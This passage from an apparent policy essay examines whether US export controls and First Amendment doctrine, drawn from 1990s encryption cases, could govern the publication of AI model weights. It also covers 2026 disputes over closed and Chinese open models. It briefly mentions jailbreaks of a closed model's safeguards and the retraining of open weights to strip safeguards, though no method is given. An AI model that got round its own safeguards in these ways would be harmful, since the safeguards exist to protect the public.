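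Anthropic's tests also suggest that the controls did little to keep the reported technique from foreigners. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer publishes model weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which does not show that Kimi K2.7 was as capable as Fable 5 overall. The government could reasonably have worried about what else a jailbreak might unlock, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

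Even so, the government restricted a model that its developer could still correct. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, monitor its use and add a new filter. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this to copies that other people run.

### Could the government stop weights before publication?

Commerce might send a similar letter to an American developer that was about to publish a powerful model. Commerce's legal position would be better in one respect than it was in June. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and they are unpublished and subject to the EAR until the developer posts them. BIS has also long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. On that view, a developer that had received a letter would need a licence to post the weights, just as it would to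 email them to a foreign company.

The main objection to treating posting as a licensable export is that publishing technology takes it outside the EAR under section 734.7, whose definition of "published" does not require the publisher to get permission first. If BIS could require a license for posting, the exclusion would protect only material that was already public. BIS has also written exceptions to the exclusion for encryption software and firearm files, but not for weights.

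As the regulations are now written, the developer probably has the better argument. The developer could raise the same objection to an interim control under 50 U.S.C. 4817 if BIS only added weights to the control list, because the exclusion for published technology applies to listed items too. BIS would also need to amend section 734.7, and such a rule would raise free-speech questions. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

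A letter with a doubtful legal basis might still work for a while. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter but obeyed it the same day, and another developer might well postpone a release rather than risk penalties. But a letter that arrived after publication would be too late, and one sent to an American company would not affect a model that a foreign developer posts from abroad.

### Open-weight models in policy later in 2026

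An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review of powerful models before their release. On 5 August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models made by American companies were exempt, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework. An article in Tech Policy Press objects to the exemption. It agrees with the technology industry that banning open models would be a mistake, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models should. A review before release would arguably be more useful for open models, since their developers cannot withdraw them afterwards.

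Officials were more hostile to Chinese open models. Some suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as Lawfare reported in September. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

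Export controls are poorly suited to keeping Chinese models out of the United States. An American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it, and published weights are outside the EAR anyway. The president's powers over technology imported from foreign adversaries would be a more natural basis for restrictions. Treasury sanctions are another option, but opponents would probably argue that weights are protected "informational materials".

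By autumn, some analysts thought the government might also restrict American open models. In late October the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. An August article in Just Security had already warned that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models.

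In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint under current law is computing power. A Chinese company can freely download the weights of an American open model, but it needs many advanced chips to train a successor or serve many customers. Under the November rule, an overseas data centre may need a licence to provide that much computing power on American chips. But the rule applies only above a set amount of computing power, and it does not affect a company that uses Chinese chips or a person who runs a small open model on their own computer.

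## Do the reasons for freeing encryption code apply to model weights?

The reasons for freeing encryption code apply only partly to model weights. Opponents of encryption controls argued that source code was speech, that foreigners already had strong encryption, and that encryption protected its users. The speech argument is weaker for weights, because nobody can read them. Foreign availability is a good reason not to control a model that Chinese developers have already matched, but a poor reason not to control weights more capable than any already public. A capable general model can also help an attacker in ways that a cipher can't.

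### What the courts decided about encryption code

Three Americans challenged the encryption controls in court in the 1990s, and only one of them won an appeals court ruling that still stands.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department let the book go abroad freely but classed a diskette holding the same code as a munition. Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the control on the diskette. He ruled that the control was content-neutral and passed the O'Brien test, which comes from a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under that test, the government may restrict conduct that has an expressive side if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression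 and limits no more speech than necessary. The district court's later opinion, *Karn v. United States Department of State*, records that an appeals court returned the case in 1997 for another look at Karn's administrative-law claim, because encryption had since moved to the Commerce Department.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, was more successful for a while. As a doctoral student he had devised a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export the source code, or even his academic paper about it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel treated the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

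The majority considered source code expressive because programmers write it in a language that people can read, and a computer cannot run it until a compiler translates it. Cryptographers used it much as mathematicians use equations. It stated a method more precisely than prose could, and colleagues could compile it to test whether the cipher was secure. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did, but the judges answered that expression is still protected when it also has a function. Otherwise, they reasoned, the government could require licenses for speech once computers obeyed spoken commands. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and few can read it.

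The Ninth Circuit's ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it did not rule on object code. The court objected to three features of the licensing scheme: officials could refuse a licence on vague national-interest grounds, they had no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

Even that ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a Justice Department lawyer told the judge that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and she dismissed the case without deciding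 whether they were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government threatened to enforce them against him.

The ruling that still stands came in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said national security can outweigh that protection if the government proves that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". They did not decide whether the encryption controls met this standard, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the 2000 rules. Their decision binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

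No court ordered the government to adopt today's exemption. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure for it, but the Commerce Department wrote it as a matter of policy and has never conceded that the Constitution requires it.

### Are model weights speech?

No American court appears to have ruled on this, and legal scholars disagree.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the reasoning in Bernstein's case counts against weights. Source code was expressive because people read it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer learns nothing from them without running the model or analysing it by computer. They are therefore closer to object code. Rozenshtein also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over, but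 that does not make the padlock speech. (He writes that the government settled with Bernstein, which conflicts with Bernstein's own account, but his argument does not depend on it.)

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might release weights as a protest against regulation, and a restriction that stopped people from using models at all might violate their rights. But most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

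He extended the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, about a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. They point out that weights are produced by a training process and not written by a human, so they are almost never anyone's message. Even if a court found some expression in the weights, a law aimed at what they can do would only have to pass something like the O'Brien test. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

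Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Strict scrutiny is a much harder test for the government, which must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Paradis separates the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Those data encode a huge body of speech that the developers selected and arranged, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expression. He argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read the numbers, because they can't read the pits on a music CD either. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, so the weights carry a point of view.

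In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) also relies on *Moody* and adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. But he mainly argues that the First Amendment protects what models produce. A court could accept that and still allow controls on weights, as Trevino and Nikolich propose.

Rozenshtein's side has the better argument about ordinary export controls, which target what a model can do. The comparison with a compilation is loose, because a CD player plays the song that musicians recorded, whereas a model produces answers that nobody wrote. Paradis is more convincing about a government that singles out models for their opinions. Rozenshtein's argument also has a gap, because some researchers study weights directly and share them so that others can check their findings. This sharing resembles the peer review that impressed the judges in Bernstein's case. An academic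 who posts a small model for this purpose would have a stronger claim than a company releasing a product.

Vagle wants any licensing system to include speech protections. The Supreme Court set out a suitable list in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case that the Ninth Circuit applied to encryption. The censor must decide within a short fixed period, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the need for the restriction. The "is informed" letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 falls well short of these protections, because Commerce did not have to go to court to impose it.

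### What if foreigners already have it?

Karn's lawsuit also showed the limits of the encryption controls. In his *Amended Complaint*, he alleged that foreign websites already offered working copies of several of the ciphers on his diskette. Anyone abroad could also buy the book and type in the code. But the government cared more about slowing the spread of encryption than stopping it completely. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that wider use would help foreign intelligence targets conceal their communications. A control can slow the spread even if determined buyers get round it, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software.

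A similar futility argument can now be made against controlling weights, because Chinese developers release open-weight models close to the best closed ones. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

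On those figures, stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would have kept very little from people abroad, because they could download a better Chinese model. The main effect would have been fewer users for Amazon. If a court treated weights as speech, the government would also struggle to meet the Sixth Circuit's standard, which requires it to show that the restriction directly reduces a real harm.

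A control on a first release at the frontier is different because it would delay access to new abilities by roughly the time open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose an American company published the weights of the best closed model on the market. If the gap stayed at three months, everyone would gain the model's general abilities about three months early. The head start would be longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

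The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Software companies could use six months with a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same help. If nobody used the time to prepare, the control would only postpone the harm. The delay could also be longer than these estimates, because Raschka's figure compares open models with closed ones that the public can use. Developers hold back some of their most capable models, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to selected partners.

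Foreign availability could also end more easily for weights than for ciphers. A competent programmer can write a cipher from a published description, so its availability did not depend on any particular supplier. Recreating a leading model from a research paper takes enormous computing power. If Moonshot AI and a few of its rivals stopped publishing weights, or if the Chinese government stopped them, the gap between American models and openly available foreign ones would widen, and an American release would matter more. The US government therefore needs a current estimate of that gap each time it considers a control.

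Neither code nor weights can be recalled after publication. BIS gave this as a reason for dropping its controls on published object code in 2011, and it applies equally to weights that are already online. But for unpublished weights it is a reason for caution, because the developer cannot undo a mistake. The government faced this problem in 1979, when it got a court order barring *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

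### Who gains and who gets hurt?

Encryption mainly protects its users. The Ninth Circuit noted that people were sending card numbers and private messages over networks that others could easily tap, and that encryption might restore some of the privacy they had lost. Criminals also use it to hide their messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. A capable AI model can help attackers choose a victim and find a way into the computer, which encryption can't do. The model can equally help the victim find the weakness first.

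Supporters of open weights emphasise the second use. BIS accepted in January 2025 that open weights help independent safety research. They also let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier. Nobody can switch that model off remotely, an advantage that became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight. The usual reply is that a good open model provides most of these benefits even if it is not the most capable. A hospital that summarises patient records would lose little by waiting a few months for a better model, but someone defending a network against attackers who already have the latest closed models might lose much more.

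Supporters of limits argue that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Supporters of openness respond that closed models' safeguards fail too, as Amazon's researchers demonstrated with Fable 5, and that attackers can use Chinese models instead. This is a good answer for abilities that are already public, but it is less persuasive at the frontier, where the developer of a closed model can still block a new technique for bypassing its safeguards, as Anthropic did.

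In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, weighed these arguments in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which BIS later cited. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It considered marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to the danger from closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

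The marginal-risk test is still the right one, but the facts have changed. Strong Chinese open models have reduced the risk that a typical American release adds. However, the most capable models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a frontier release could add more risk than any release did in 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. The White House's 2026 pre-release review exempts American open-weight models, which also makes it harder to collect the evidence that the NTIA wanted.

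### Would an email notice help?

Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, but training a frontier model takes far greater resources. The AI Diffusion Rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months. A rule for frontier weights would therefore affect a few well-funded developers, whom the government could easily identify, whereas the encryption rules burdened students, hobbyists and academics, many of whom had no lawyer.

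That makes a notice requirement more practical for weights, but a copy of the encryption notice would achieve very little. The encryption notice may alert the National Security Agency to a cipher its analysts have never seen. But companies announce major models publicly and officials can download the weights, so officials would learn almost nothing new from an email on the day of release.

If developers gave notice a month before release, government experts could test the model and warn software companies about flaws it could exploit. Besides the model's internet address, the experts would need access to the model or at least the developer's own test results. The rule would also need a threshold for which models require notice, since people constantly adapt open models and post the new versions. A similar problem arose with encryption. At the 2002 hearing in Bernstein's case, the government's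 lawyer assured the judge that officials did not want an email every time collaborating researchers changed an algorithm.

An advance notice would raise some of the same legal objections as a licence. In January 2000 Bernstein's lawyers argued that even the encryption notice was unconstitutional, because nobody had to notify the government before printing the same code on paper. No court decided the point. A fixed waiting period with no power to block the release would be easier to defend than a licence. But if testers found something alarming during that period, officials could only ask the developer not to release the model, unless they had a separate legal power to stop it. Moonshot AI would not have to send a notice when it posted its next model from China.
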